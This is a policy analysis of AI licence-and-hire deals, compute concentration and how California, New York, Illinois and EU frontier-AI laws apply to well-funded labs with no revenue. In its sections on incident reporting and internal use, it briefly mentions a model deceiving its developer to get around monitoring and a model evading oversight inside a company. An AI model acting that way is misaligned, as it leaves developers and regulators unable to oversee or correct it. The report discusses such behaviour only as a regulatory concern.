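An authority that treats a licence-and-hire deal as a merger still has to show that it does harm. The usual argument for harm is that the start-up would have become a serious rival, the deal ended that prospect, no other company will take its place, and the hiring firm already has enough market power to profit from the loss. Defenders of these deals reply that most of the start-ups were failing, that their people achieve more with a large firm's compute, and that founders and investors start new labs partly because they hope for this kind of exit.

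Recent writing on AI deals relies mainly on legal argument, theory and individual cases. Fridman (2026) argues that large firms have absorbed start-ups' "competitive cores" and that US authorities should treat these deals as purchases of assets. *Acquihires in the Technology Sector* (Caminade, Kirk Fair and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research and case examples. Large firms have made only about a dozen well-known deals since 2024, too few for a good statistical study. The best quantitative evidence therefore comes from older acquisitions, and some of it applies poorly to AI labs.

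### Whether the start-up would have become a rival

The start-ups in the best-known deals had very different prospects.

| Start-up | Prospects before the deal | What happened to its own development | Hiring firm's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Tenth of 14 chatbots by visits | Turned to business customers | Microsoft's own chatbot was also small |
| Character.AI | Millions of users, high costs | Stopped training its own models | Google ran a leading lab |
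| Windsurf | About $82 million in annual revenue | Continued under Cognition | Google was one of several firms selling coding tools |
| Groq | Working chips, valued at about $7 billion | Continued without most of its staff | Nvidia dominated AI chips |
| Poolside | Had lost the chips it needed | Stopped building frontier models | Nvidia trained its own open models |

Groq comes closest to meeting all four conditions. It had a working product in a market where Nvidia was already strong, and few other companies could design a competing chip. Inflection and Poolside are much weaker cases, because both were struggling before their deals.

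Character.AI is harder to judge. According to *Reverse Acquihires in AI* (Haekens, 2026), the company stopped developing models because it lacked the capital to train them, which supports the view that it was too weak to be a rival. But Google had just paid $2.7 billion, which went to investors and employees instead of training. Google would presumably not have paid that much if the founders had stayed, so the company could not have received the same money and kept its research team.

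Absorbing a lab can harm competition even if the lab was unlikely to succeed. Suppose large firms absorb 100 labs, each with a 3% chance of reaching the frontier. On average, the public loses three frontier competitors. A competition authority that blocked all 100 deals would preserve those three, but it would also stop about 97 deals that would not have removed a frontier competitor. Nobody can tell in advance which deals would.

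Blocking a deal also doesn't keep a team together. OpenAI and Meta hired several of Thinking Machines' founders one at a time, so there was no deal for an authority to block. If half of the three promising labs would have lost their teams anyway, a ban would save only one or two competitors. An authority can do more good by identifying the few deals that look like Groq's than by treating all deals alike.

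### What happened to drugs that competed with the buyer's own

The best evidence that large companies buy rivals to stop them comes from the drug industry. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) gives the example of Questcor, which sold the only drug of its kind for a group of rare conditions, including infantile spasms. In 2013 Questcor bought the US rights to develop a synthetic competitor, Synacthen, but did not develop it.

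To find out how common this was, they followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies across about 25 years. They counted a project as overlapping if it treated the same kind of disease through the same biological mechanism as one of the buyer's own drugs or projects. Overlapping and non-overlapping projects had developed at similar rates before the companies were sold. Afterwards, overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to show continued development than those that didn't overlap.

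The drop was concentrated where the buyer had few competitors and where its own drug was far from losing patent protection, the cases in which a new drug would have cost the buyer most. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions they studied were "killer acquisitions", or about 46 to 63 a year.

They also found evidence against two innocent explanations for dropping the drugs. One is that buyers wanted the targets' scientists for better work, but only 22% of the targets' inventors ever worked for the buyer, and those who did became no more productive. The other is that buyers were just acquiring what was left of unsuccessful companies, but the drugs were not already failing before the sale.

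The drug-industry estimate of 5.3% to 7.4% should not be applied to AI deals. The idea that the buyer wanted the people fits AI deals well, though it failed to explain the drug deals. Almost all of Inflection's staff moved to Microsoft, and most of Groq's moved to Nvidia. AI research also lacks the drug industry's fixed categories and public trial stages, so researchers could not easily tell which of two labs' projects overlapped or when one had stopped.

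The buyer's incentive does apply to these deals. A company gains less from a new product when many of the sales would replace those of its existing product, especially if it has few competitors. Nvidia had this incentive with Groq, whose chips competed with its own. The deal will look like an ordinary purchase of useful technology if Nvidia builds Groq's designs into its products, but more like Questcor's if it shelves them and moves the engineers to other work.

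The study also suggests that deals that escape review are worse than average. Purchases of overlapping drugs clustered just below the price at which companies had to notify the US authorities, while other purchases did not. The overlapping drugs bought just below that price were more likely to be dropped and less likely to reach the market. The same pattern is possible in AI, where companies avoid notification through the form of the deal rather than its price, but nobody has yet shown it.

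### Hiring a team to keep it from a competitor

A deal can do harm even if the start-up would never have competed with the hiring firm. In January 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador warned that firms might hire researchers to keep them from rivals. He compared this to "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor", according to the law firm Proskauer.

Benkert, Letina and Liu (2023), in *Startup Acquisitions*, show how this could happen. In their model, two large firms compete, while a start-up works in an unrelated market. Each large firm may be a good or bad match for the start-up's team, and only that firm knows which. One of the large firms discovers the start-up and can make an offer before the other.

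Suppose each large firm earns $100 million and the start-up earns $10 million. A firm that hires a well-matched team earns $130 million, and its competitor's profit falls to $80 million. A firm that hires a badly matched team earns $105 million, which is $5 million less than the firm and the start-up would have earned separately.

If the firm that moves first is a bad match, it can buy the start-up for $10 million and end up with $95 million. If it passes, it keeps $100 million unless its competitor turns out to be a good match, in which case it is left with $80 million. It therefore buys a team it cannot use well when:

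chance that the competitor is a good match × $20 million > $5 million

The firm hoards talent if that chance is above 25%. A well-matched firm would always buy, so the share of bad deals changes sharply around this point:

| Chance that a firm is a good match | What a badly matched first firm does | Share of deals that waste the team |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Passes | None |
| 30% | Buys | 70% |
| 90% | Buys | 10% |

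If good matches between a team and the firm that hires it benefit consumers and bad ones hurt them, a ban on these deals does the most good when good matches are moderately common. When good matches are rare, hoarding teams isn't worth the price, and when they are common, most deals put the team where it is most useful. A regulator who can't observe how well a team fits will struggle to tell which case applies.

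A firm that buys a patent it cannot use well can license it to a competitor that can, and both gain. But it cannot sell or license its employees, so it has to keep them or risk losing them to the competitor it was trying to stop.

The model fits small, little-known start-ups better than famous labs. Hoarding depends on one firm reaching the team first, and is less common if firms bid at the same time or the start-up can bargain hard. Every large AI company knew who Noam Shazeer was before Google hired him back, and both OpenAI and Google wanted Windsurf's team. Benkert and colleagues also find that hoarding is most likely when there are few competitors, especially when a dominant firm faces a challenger, which describes Nvidia's market better than the market for AI models.

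The jobs given to the hired leaders are also evidence against the idea that firms were simply hoarding talent. Microsoft put Mustafa Suleyman in charge of its consumer AI, and Meta gave Alexandr Wang a new lab to run. Much less is known about the engineers who moved with them, and a firm might use a team's leaders well while wasting the time of many others.

A challenger that hoards researchers can increase competition. Meta's hiring makes it harder for other companies to find researchers, but Meta was behind the leaders and hired to catch up. If it succeeds, customers will have another strong developer to choose from. The same deal would be much harder to defend if the company already led the field.

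### Whether these deals hold down researchers' pay

Large firms can also gain by removing an employer that would compete for the same people. *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power* (Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke, 2024) uses this to explain why a firm would pay a start-up's shareholders when it could just hire the staff. Monopsony is market power held by a buyer, which here lets an employer pay less because workers have few alternatives.

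Suppose a researcher produces $10 million a year at a start-up and would produce $11 million at a large firm. The researcher likes the start-up enough to give up $2 million a year to stay there, and currently earns $3 million.

If the large firm tries to hire the researcher directly, it can offer up to $11 million. The start-up can keep the researcher by offering $9 million, because the researcher values enjoying the work there at another $2 million. The researcher stays and is much better off.

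If the large firm buys the start-up instead, it has to pay $7 million, what the start-up would have made from the researcher at the current salary. The researcher's pay stays at $3 million because no other employer is now bidding. The firm spends $10 million to get $11 million of work. The researcher gets no raise and loses the $2 million benefit of working at the start-up. Counting that benefit, the move reduces total value from $12 million to $11 million.

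The licence fee in a licence-and-hire deal can have a similar effect, because it compensates the start-up for letting its staff leave instead of making counter-offers. Inflection and its shareholders were paid partly to waive claims over Microsoft's hiring. But leading AI researchers usually have several possible employers, and Bar-Isaac and colleagues note that competition from other potential buyers makes this strategy less attractive. About half of the money in Google's Windsurf deal went on pay for roughly 40 people, so that deal does not appear to have held their wages down.

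The model may fit less famous employees better. An engineer who is useful mainly as part of a particular team has fewer outside offers, and may lose a good bargaining position when the team's leaders and the start-up's board agree to the move. Companies do not publish the pay data that would show whether this happens.

### Whether the people stay and achieve more

The main argument for these deals is that researchers can do more at a firm with more chips and data, but they have to stay long enough for this to matter. *Organizational Mismatch* (Kim, 2020) used US Census data on 3,700 acquisitions of young high-tech companies between 1990 and 2011. It compared about 230,000 employees of the acquired companies with people of similar age, pay and gender whom the same buyer hired normally in the same year.

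In the first year after the acquisition, 34% of acquired workers left, compared with 12% of regular hires. The gap narrowed later, but over three years acquired workers were still about 15% more likely to leave. Buyers probably lost more acquired workers than this, because Kim excluded people who never started work at the buyer or stayed for less than two quarters.

Kim attributes much of the gap to choice. Regular hires chose to join the buyer, while most employees of an acquired start-up have no say in who buys it. People left more often when they moved from an entrepreneurial company to one with a very different culture, and highly paid people were particularly likely to leave. Resignations can't be separated from dismissals in the data, although acquired employees and regular hires were about equally likely to be unemployed after leaving.

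A licence-and-hire deal removes much of this problem because each person gets an individual offer and can refuse it. Founders usually move too. *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, the published version of the research, found a smaller gap in departures when the founders stayed with the team and when the buyer kept the start-up as a separate unit. The 34% figure is therefore probably too high for AI deals. The paper's main results also exclude founders and the first employees, who are often the people an AI firm most wants.

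But AI researchers receive far more outside offers than most workers in the study did, and some of those hired from labs have left their new employers within a year. If a team's leaders leave the hiring firm, the remaining group may be less productive than it was at the start-up.

Even if everyone stays, when chips are scarce the hiring firm has to take the new team's chips from its other researchers or customers. Society gains only the difference between what the new team does with those chips and what the previous users would have done. That gain could be large if a start-up's best idea was waiting for chips, as Poolside said its team was, but small if the new team mostly repeats work already under way.

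Merging teams can also reduce the number of separate attempts at a problem. Suppose five labs each have a 10% chance of finding an important new method. If their chances are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one will find it. A large firm that hired all five teams might match that if it gave each team more chips and let all five continue, but probably not if it put everyone on its main model. Microsoft moved Inflection's team to Copilot, so at least in that case the separate attempt ended.

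### Whether the hope of a deal brings in new labs

If investors expect large firms to rescue failing labs, they may fund more labs. New labs would then replace some of those that disappear, which would weaken the argument that these deals harm competition. Engine (2022), a US group that lobbies for start-ups, describes an "especially strong and positive relationship" between acquisitions and investment in start-ups. This does not show that acquisitions cause investment, because both rise when technology companies are doing well. Engine also has an interest in opposing stricter merger rules.

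Killer acquisitions reduced the development of existing drug projects, but Cunningham and colleagues also allow that the chance of selling to a large company may have encouraged people to start projects. They therefore leave open whether society gained or lost overall. They add that the hope of being bought can steer research towards whatever large companies want to buy.

Acquisitions can discourage new companies too. Benkert and colleagues cite research on "kill zones", areas close to a dominant firm's business where investors avoid funding start-ups because the firm might buy, copy or outspend them. AI research shows little sign of one. According to Radical Ventures, neolabs raised about $37 billion in a single year, after the largest firms had already made several licence-and-hire deals. Eight neolabs have raised at least $1 billion in one round since the start of 2025.

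This does not prove that the deals helped, because excitement about AI drove both the funding and the deals. The earlier example gives a rough idea of how much a rescue is worth to investors. An investor who wanted a return of 10% a year needed odds almost a third better if no buyer would rescue the lab. Without the prospect of a rescue, some labs would lose their funding, but those with the strongest teams probably wouldn't.

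A stricter rule would not necessarily remove the prospect of a licence-and-hire deal. If authorities reviewed these deals as they review acquisitions and cleared most of them, investors would face a delay and a small risk of refusal. A lab with a few months of cash could still fail during the delay, so a quick review of deals involving failing companies would matter more to investors than a lenient standard for everyone.

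Counting labs also doesn't fully show whether a start-up has been replaced. Forty labs working on world models, simulated environments and new training methods do not replace a chip company such as Groq, or a supplier that many developers relied on. Before Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, Google was Scale's largest client, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Scale prepares training data, so its customers have to reveal something about the models they are planning. A customer might reasonably stop using a supplier partly owned by a competitor. Losing a shared supplier in this way can harm developers even if Scale and Meta never competed with each other.

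### Who holds the compute

Competition law mostly concerns markets, but people who worry about powerful AI often care more about concentration of capability. This is how far a few organisations control what is needed to build and run the strongest AI models, chiefly chips, skilled researchers and the models themselves. Market share measures sales, so it can differ from control of capability. For example, SSI has no market share but might have an important method, and a company with a popular chatbot may depend on another firm's model.

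Ownership of compute is highly concentrated and has become more so. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest US owners. The estimates rely on chip makers' accounts and analysts' reports. They leave out smuggled chips, so the Chinese share may be too low.

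Companies often use AI chips that other companies own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as the cloud company's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much compute the leading developers had available at the end of 2025. The table also shows how much compute a lab could rent for a year with $1 billion, at the chip prices given earlier.

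| Developer | Compute available, in H100-equivalents | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Just under 2 million | Google |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Amazon, Google |
| Meta's frontier AI lab | About 1 million | Meta |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | xAI |
| A lab spending $1 billion on rent | 0.03 to 0.05 million | Cloud companies |

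The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain, because they are based on the assumption that each lab gets roughly half of its parent company's chips. The five leading developers together probably used less than half of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents then in operation. Much of the rest ran advertising systems, smaller models and other companies' AI.

Neolabs add little to these totals. If they spent 60% of the $40 billion they have raised on renting compute for one year, they would get between 0.7 million and 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about as many as Anthropic had at the end of 2025. In practice they will spend the money over several years, while the leaders' supply keeps growing.

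OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, so a 20% share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five. The companies would probably run into limits on money and chip production first, so this is not a forecast, but it shows that compute use could become much more concentrated even if no company bought another.

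Control over models is less concentrated than control over compute. Chinese companies own about a twentieth of the chips, yet Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that open models such as DeepSeek's were not far behind the leaders in quality. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run these models, and a company left behind after a licence-and-hire deal can build on them, as Character.AI did. But running a good model for millions of users still takes a great many chips, so open models widen access to capability more than they widen the ability to deploy it at scale.

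### What cloud companies get from the labs they fund

A lab can be legally independent and still pass much of its money and knowledge to a large firm. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025) covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It draws on confidential documents that the five companies had to provide.

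The partnerships required the labs to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services. According to the public figures in the report, Google had invested about $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which had committed to spend at least $3 billion with Google. Anthropic had also agreed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon, not counting any commitment attached to Amazon's most recent $4 billion investment. One cloud company noted in an internal document that it took little risk by building data centres for its partner, because it could rent the chips to other customers or use them itself if the lab ran out of money.

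Some terms limited how the labs could sell their models. At least one partnership effectively required the lab to offer its models through its partner's cloud on equal terms with its own service, so the lab couldn't release a new model to its own customers first or keep a better version for them. At least one lab also had to give its partner advance notice of important decisions.

Cloud companies also received access to the labs' technology. Several partnerships let them see models, research or training methods, and some let them test or sell products based on these. One company described its partnership as a "bridge" that would help it learn to develop frontier models. Executives at another agreed that it made little sense to pay for the same kind of research twice after investing in their partner. That company could have become a separate frontier developer but chose to rely on one it had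 funded.

In return, the labs received billions of dollars and large discounts on computing, and Microsoft built a supercomputer that only OpenAI could use. Without such help, perhaps neither lab would have reached the frontier. The FTC staff did not find that any company had broken the law, and said their study was not a full economic analysis. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, noted that the report's significance was uncertain under the Trump administration because the study dated from the Biden administration.

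Some of the restrictions have also loosened. OpenAI described Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider in 2019 and again in 2023, but has since rented chips from Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Anthropic has agreed to rent a whole data centre from xAI, a rival developer, as part of a contract worth up to $15 billion a year. Both labs gained bargaining power as their sales grew. A pre-product lab has no sales and far fewer alternatives, so it may have to accept stricter terms. However, it can seek competing offers from Nvidia and several cloud companies, which OpenAI could not do in 2019.

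The contracts of pre-product labs are secret, so outsiders can't check how many contain similar terms. The most important term to look for would be a right to block a sale to a competitor. Benkert and colleagues find that a large firm may prefer buying a partial stake that carries this right to buying the whole start-up. Each such stake wastes less talent than a full acquisition because the team keeps working at the start-up, but stakes cost less, so firms buy more of them. A chip maker with stakes in seven labs could affect where many teams end up without hiring any of them.

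### Whether new labs spread capability or return it

New labs draw researchers away from the largest firms, especially Google DeepMind. Radical Ventures also identified founding teams that came straight from universities such as Stanford, Oxford and Cambridge and had never worked in industry. Founders can pursue ideas that a large lab has rejected, and they can choose what to publish and whom to work with.

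Google has also gained people from AI startups, including some former employees. Its deals with Character.AI, Windsurf and Contextual AI added roughly 90 people, while about 40 people had left Google to found neolabs. These figures are not directly comparable, because nobody has counted the colleagues who left with the founders, and some of the people Google hired had never worked there before. DeepMind's large number of departing founders also partly reflects its size and age, so a fair comparison with other labs would need the share of researchers who left each one.

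Labs rarely remain frontier developers after their teams leave in a licence-and-hire deal, as Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and Poolside show. The deals did not necessarily cause this, because Poolside had given up frontier development before Nvidia's deal and the others might have given it up without a deal. But the researchers took their knowledge to Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia, which already owned a large share of the world's chips or made them.

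Anthropic is the best example of a new lab spreading capability. Its founders left OpenAI in 2021, and it now competes with OpenAI for customers, researchers and compute. A single success on that scale can spread capability more than dozens of small labs do. Anthropic's success did not spread ownership of compute, however, because the company grew by renting chips from Amazon and Google, which both own shares in it.

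Pre-product labs therefore spread research decisions more widely than the physical means to carry them out. This may last only until a lab needs more money than investors will provide. A large firm can then hire the team or supply the chips on its own terms. A lab can make its contribution last longer by releasing its model for anyone to download, because a firm that later hires the team cannot take those copies back. For example, if Reflection AI releases its model as planned, others could keep using it even if Nvidia bought the company.

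## Oversight of frontier developers without revenue

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier AI developers since 2025, but the main duties in these laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The duties in the EU's AI Act begin when a company puts a model on the market. Most of these duties therefore do not apply to a lab that has raised billions but sells nothing and does not release its model, however capable the model is.

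### What brings a lab under each law

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a "frontier developer" by computing power. The term covers anyone who has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, or who has started a training run that they intend to take past that threshold. Fine-tuning and other later training of the same model count towards the total, but separate experiments don't.

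At the chip prices and utilisation given earlier, 10^26 operations cost about $190 million to $440 million. A lab with $2 billion could afford that, but would have to put an unusually large share of its money into one model. If it spent 60% on compute and divided that as OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai did, its final runs would get only $115 million to $271 million in total. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's briefing, counts only a handful of models above the threshold at present, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

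SB 53 defines "large frontier developers" as frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Money from investors is not revenue, and even if interest on unspent cash counted, $2 billion at 4% would earn only $80 million a year. A lab whose annual revenue first passed $500 million in 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028.

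New York and Illinois copied both thresholds. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that it exempts universities doing academic research, which California's law does not. Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, adds yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. The details of SB 315 here come from the version the state Senate passed, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the same two thresholds for the signed law.

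The EU's AI Act has no revenue threshold. Its duties for general-purpose models apply to companies that place a model on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Developers of such models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The EU's voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply, which includes writing a safety framework and, in most cases, letting independent evaluators test the model.

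The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. Its preamble also excludes models used purely for internal processes, as long as the processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. This could matter to a company such as Periodic Labs if it uses an unreleased model to develop materials for paying customers. Under the state laws, that would not count as deploying the model, because the customers never get access to it.

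### A lab with $2 billion and no customers

A hypothetical lab has raised $2 billion, has never sold anything and spends $600 million on one training run. That sum pays for about 1.4 to 3.2 × 10^26 operations, so the lab is a frontier developer. Only its own researchers use the finished model, and they work in California, New York and Illinois. No other company controls the lab. The table shows its position in January 2027.

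| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | No, revenue too low | No, revenue too low | No, revenue too low | No, model not on the market |
| Send regulators regular summaries of risks from internal use | No, revenue too low | No, revenue too low | No, revenue too low | No |
| Publish basic facts about the model | Only on release | Only on release | Only on release | Only on release |
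| Report critical safety incidents | Yes, within 15 days | Yes, within 72 hours | Yes, within 72 hours | No |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No specific duty |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Not in this law | Yes | No |
| Disclose owners of 5% or more | Not in this law | No, revenue too low | No, revenue too low | No |
| Pay for an independent audit | Not in this law | Not in this law | No, revenue too low | No |
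| Civil penalty for failing to report an incident | None | None | None | None |

Incident reporting is the most important duty left, but it is narrow. Most reportable events involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This could happen with an internal model, but a lab has to report only what it discovers, and without a framework it has no legal duty to look. A lab that monitors its models carefully could therefore have more to report than one that hardly monitors them.

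All three states require every frontier developer to report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but their civil penalty provisions mention only large frontier developers (last row), which weakens the duty further. California's attorney general might be able to use the state's general law against unfair business practices instead.

California's whistleblower rules are easier to enforce, because employees can sue and recover their lawyers' fees. They protect people "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A lab of 40 people may have nobody in that job, so the special protection might not cover anyone there. California's ordinary whistleblower law would still protect staff who report that their employer is breaking the law, but a dangerous experiment may be legal.

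The lab would take on new duties as soon as it released the model. In the three states, it would only have to publish a short report listing details such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions. In the EU, it would face the full set of duties for models with systemic risk, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab with no sales would pay at most €15 million, less than 1% of what it had raised.

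### Whose revenue counts, and which uses

The three state laws define an affiliate as a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. If Google bought the imagined lab, Google's revenue would count and the lab would immediately become a large frontier developer. If Google and Nvidia each held 10%, their revenue would not count, even if they supplied all the lab's chips.

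SB 53 does not define control. US securities law, which defines an affiliate in almost the same way, treats control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, and a large minority stake can sometimes give an investor that power. A strategic investor with special rights over a lab's decisions might therefore count as an affiliate, but regulators would have to see the contract to know. New York and Illinois require owners' names only from labs that are already large developers. A pre-product lab's ownership can therefore remain secret, even though it could help determine whether the lab is a large developer.

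A "person" can be an individual, so a founder's other businesses may count. If one person controlled both a new lab and a company with $1 billion in sales, the lab would be a large developer from the start. This could matter for labs whose founders have kept unusually strong voting power.

The laws cover internal use. They define catastrophic risk to include risks from developing, storing and using a model, and large developers must assess the danger that a model will evade oversight inside the company. They must also send the state a summary of any such assessments every three months or on another agreed schedule. But these duties depend on the developer's revenue, which is a strange test for internal use, because signing up customers doesn't change what the model can do or how much access staff give it, and the risk depends on both.

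### Regulating by research spending

In 2025 Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House that year, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, proposed a different trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They would apply the main duties to companies that spend very large amounts on AI research and development. They argue that compute thresholds for individual models go out of date as developers get more ability from less training. Many risks also come from how a company operates as a whole, including how it secures its research and uses unreleased models.

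A threshold of $1 billion in annual research spending would have covered OpenAI in 2024, when it spent about $5 billion on research compute alone. The imagined lab would pass it only if it spent half its money in one year, and Discovery Loop would fall short if it spread its $1.2 billion over two years. A threshold of $500 million would cover both of these labs and still exclude most of the roughly 40 neolabs in Radical Ventures' count.

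Research spending is a better test than revenue for these labs because it measures what they do, but it is harder to define. A law would have to separate research on general models from other AI work, such as the systems Meta spends heavily on to choose which posts and advertisements to show, or self-driving software, on which a carmaker might spend $1 billion. Regulators would also need a rule for valuing compute credits and pay in shares, since a lab could otherwise value them low enough to stay below the threshold. Spending on safety research should probably not count, or a lab near the threshold would have a reason to cut it.

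The greater difficulty is a cheap but dangerous model. Mirendil trained its model for less than $10 million. At the prices used above, that buys at most about 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the state threshold and half of the EU's. Nobody has suggested that this model is dangerous, but if research by AI agents keeps reducing costs, a lab could do important work while staying below every limit on compute or spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for a law that combines company-based triggers with others. For example, a law could also cover any lab whose model showed dangerous abilities in a test, though someone would have to run the test to find out whether the law applied.

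There are good reasons to spare small companies from heavy duties. Compliance has fixed costs, which weigh more on a small team. If it took five people and $3 million a year, those five would be 12% of the staff at a lab of 43 but only 0.1% at a company of 5,000. Such duties could also discourage new competitors and help the largest developers. And a company well behind the frontier adds little risk if better models are already available to anyone.

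California's legislature accepted this argument in SB 53's findings, where it wrote of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". But a lab that can pay for a $600 million training run isn't small in the relevant sense, and may not be behind the frontier. The $3 million in this example would be 0.15% of its $2 billion. The EU has a similar problem, because its code of practice lets small and medium-sized companies comply in simpler ways. A lab with fewer than 250 staff and no sales can qualify as small or medium-sized however much cash it holds, unless a large company owns a quarter or more of it.

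California could correct this fairly soon. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, with the first recommendations due by January 1, 2027. As part of that review, the department must make sure that "large frontier developer" covers "well-resourced frontier developers". A lab with $2 billion in cash is well resourced, so the department could recommend adding funds raised or annual research spending as an alternative to revenue, though the legislature would have to change the law.

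### What the labs have published

Until then, outsiders depend on what labs choose to disclose. As of early December 2026, none of the nine labs in the funding table appears to have published the kind of safety framework required of large developers, or to have announced a standing arrangement for outside safety testing. This is less certain for Thinking Machines, which has released a model and may have published test results with it. None of the nine was among the first signatories of the EU's code of practice in August 2025, although several did not yet exist.

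A lab without revenue can still write a safety framework. Magic, the coding start-up that Radical Ventures cites as a failed challenger, published an "AGI readiness policy" in 2024, before its product was generally available. The policy committed Magic to testing its models fully for dangerous abilities once they reached a specified score on a coding benchmark. A young lab can therefore commit early and delay most of the cost until its models become more capable.

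Safety is central to SSI's purpose, but the company has published almost nothing about how it pursues safety. In its founding statement in June 2024, SSI said it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while always keeping safety ahead. It has not explained how it would measure capabilities or safety, or who could stop the work if safety fell behind.

Thinking Machines made more specific promises when it launched in February 2025. It said it would prevent misuse of its released models, share methods for building safe systems, and help outside alignment researchers by publishing code, data and descriptions of how its models should behave. Outsiders can check some of this because the lab has products. But most of these promises concern models and methods it shares, and they barely cover models that only its staff use.

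When Reflection raised $2 billion, it said it would evaluate models for dangerous abilities before release. Such testing matters especially for a lab planning open models, because it can't recall them. AMI Labs says it wants to build controllable and safe systems, but that is a research goal and doesn't commit the lab to any procedure.

The labs that want AI to do AI research have the strongest reason to explain how they supervise internal models. Dean's announcement of Discovery Loop's round doesn't mention safety, but it describes custom software that the lab uses to control who or what changes its code and where each experiment runs. The software also lets the lab "automatically improve our systems" based on the results. It could also give staff a detailed record of what the agents did and a way to stop them, but the lab hasn't made public whether it uses the software this way. Geoffrey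 Hinton, one of the best-known researchers to warn about the dangers of AI, is among the lab's more than 200 individual investors, but small shareholders rarely have the right to inspect a company's research.

Rojas reports that Mirendil's platform, Lor, runs models from Anthropic and OpenAI alongside open models and Mirendil's own. Agents wrote more than 99% of the code in the lab's published training experiment. Rojas' article on the funding round mentions no safety commitments, though the lab may have made some elsewhere. Mirendil's use of other developers' models provides a limited outside check, because Anthropic and OpenAI have usage rules and can cut off customers who break them. That check would end if Mirendil switched entirely to its own models.

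### What a lab without a product avoids, and what outsiders miss

SSI's founders argued that having no product makes a lab safer, because its work is "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". A company that sells AI has to respond to competitors' releases, and may shorten its safety tests to meet a launch date. A lab with no launch date can delay a training run or abandon a risky method without disappointing customers. It also doesn't release a model that people might misuse.

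A lab without customers can come under pressure from its investors instead, as SSI reportedly has. It needs an impressive result before its next funding round, and a more capable model is easier to show investors than a careful safety process. Having no customers therefore protects a lab from commercial pressure only while its money lasts, and most strongly just after a funding round.

Releasing a product also lets outsiders learn about the model behind it. Users find failures that the developer missed, independent researchers test the model, and business customers ask about security before they sign. Journalists and regulators can compare the company's claims with how the model behaves. With an unreleased model, this information comes only from the lab or from someone who leaves it. Former staff may feel unable to talk because they have signed confidentiality agreements or still own shares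 whose value depends on the lab's reputation.

How much outside scrutiny a lab needs depends on what it does with its model. A weak model that ten researchers use for experiments needs little. A model that writes most of a lab's code, runs on thousands of chips and helps train its successor could do serious harm even if it never has a customer. At a lab with such a model, weaker commercial pressure seems a poor substitute for outside scrutiny. Confidential reports to a regulator would provide some of that scrutiny without pushing the lab to release anything.

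### When the team leaves and the commitments stay

If a start-up's researchers move to a larger firm under a licence-and-hire deal, its safety policy, other promises and any public benefit charter stay with the start-up. The hiring firm usually takes on only the obligations in the contract.

Inflection and Microsoft were among the seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, so the team that moved to Microsoft in the 2024 deal was still working for a company that had made the same promises. In May 2024, two months after losing almost all its staff, Inflection also signed the international commitments announced at the AI summit in Seoul, which included publishing a safety framework by February 2025. In early 2025, the evaluation group METR listed 12 companies with published frameworks, including Microsoft but not Inflection. By then Inflection was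 no longer training frontier models, so its missing framework probably made little practical difference.

A move can even take researchers from a pre-product lab with almost no legal duties to a company that has most of those duties. Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia all have far more than $500 million in revenue, so any of them that trains a model above the compute threshold must publish a framework that covers internal use.

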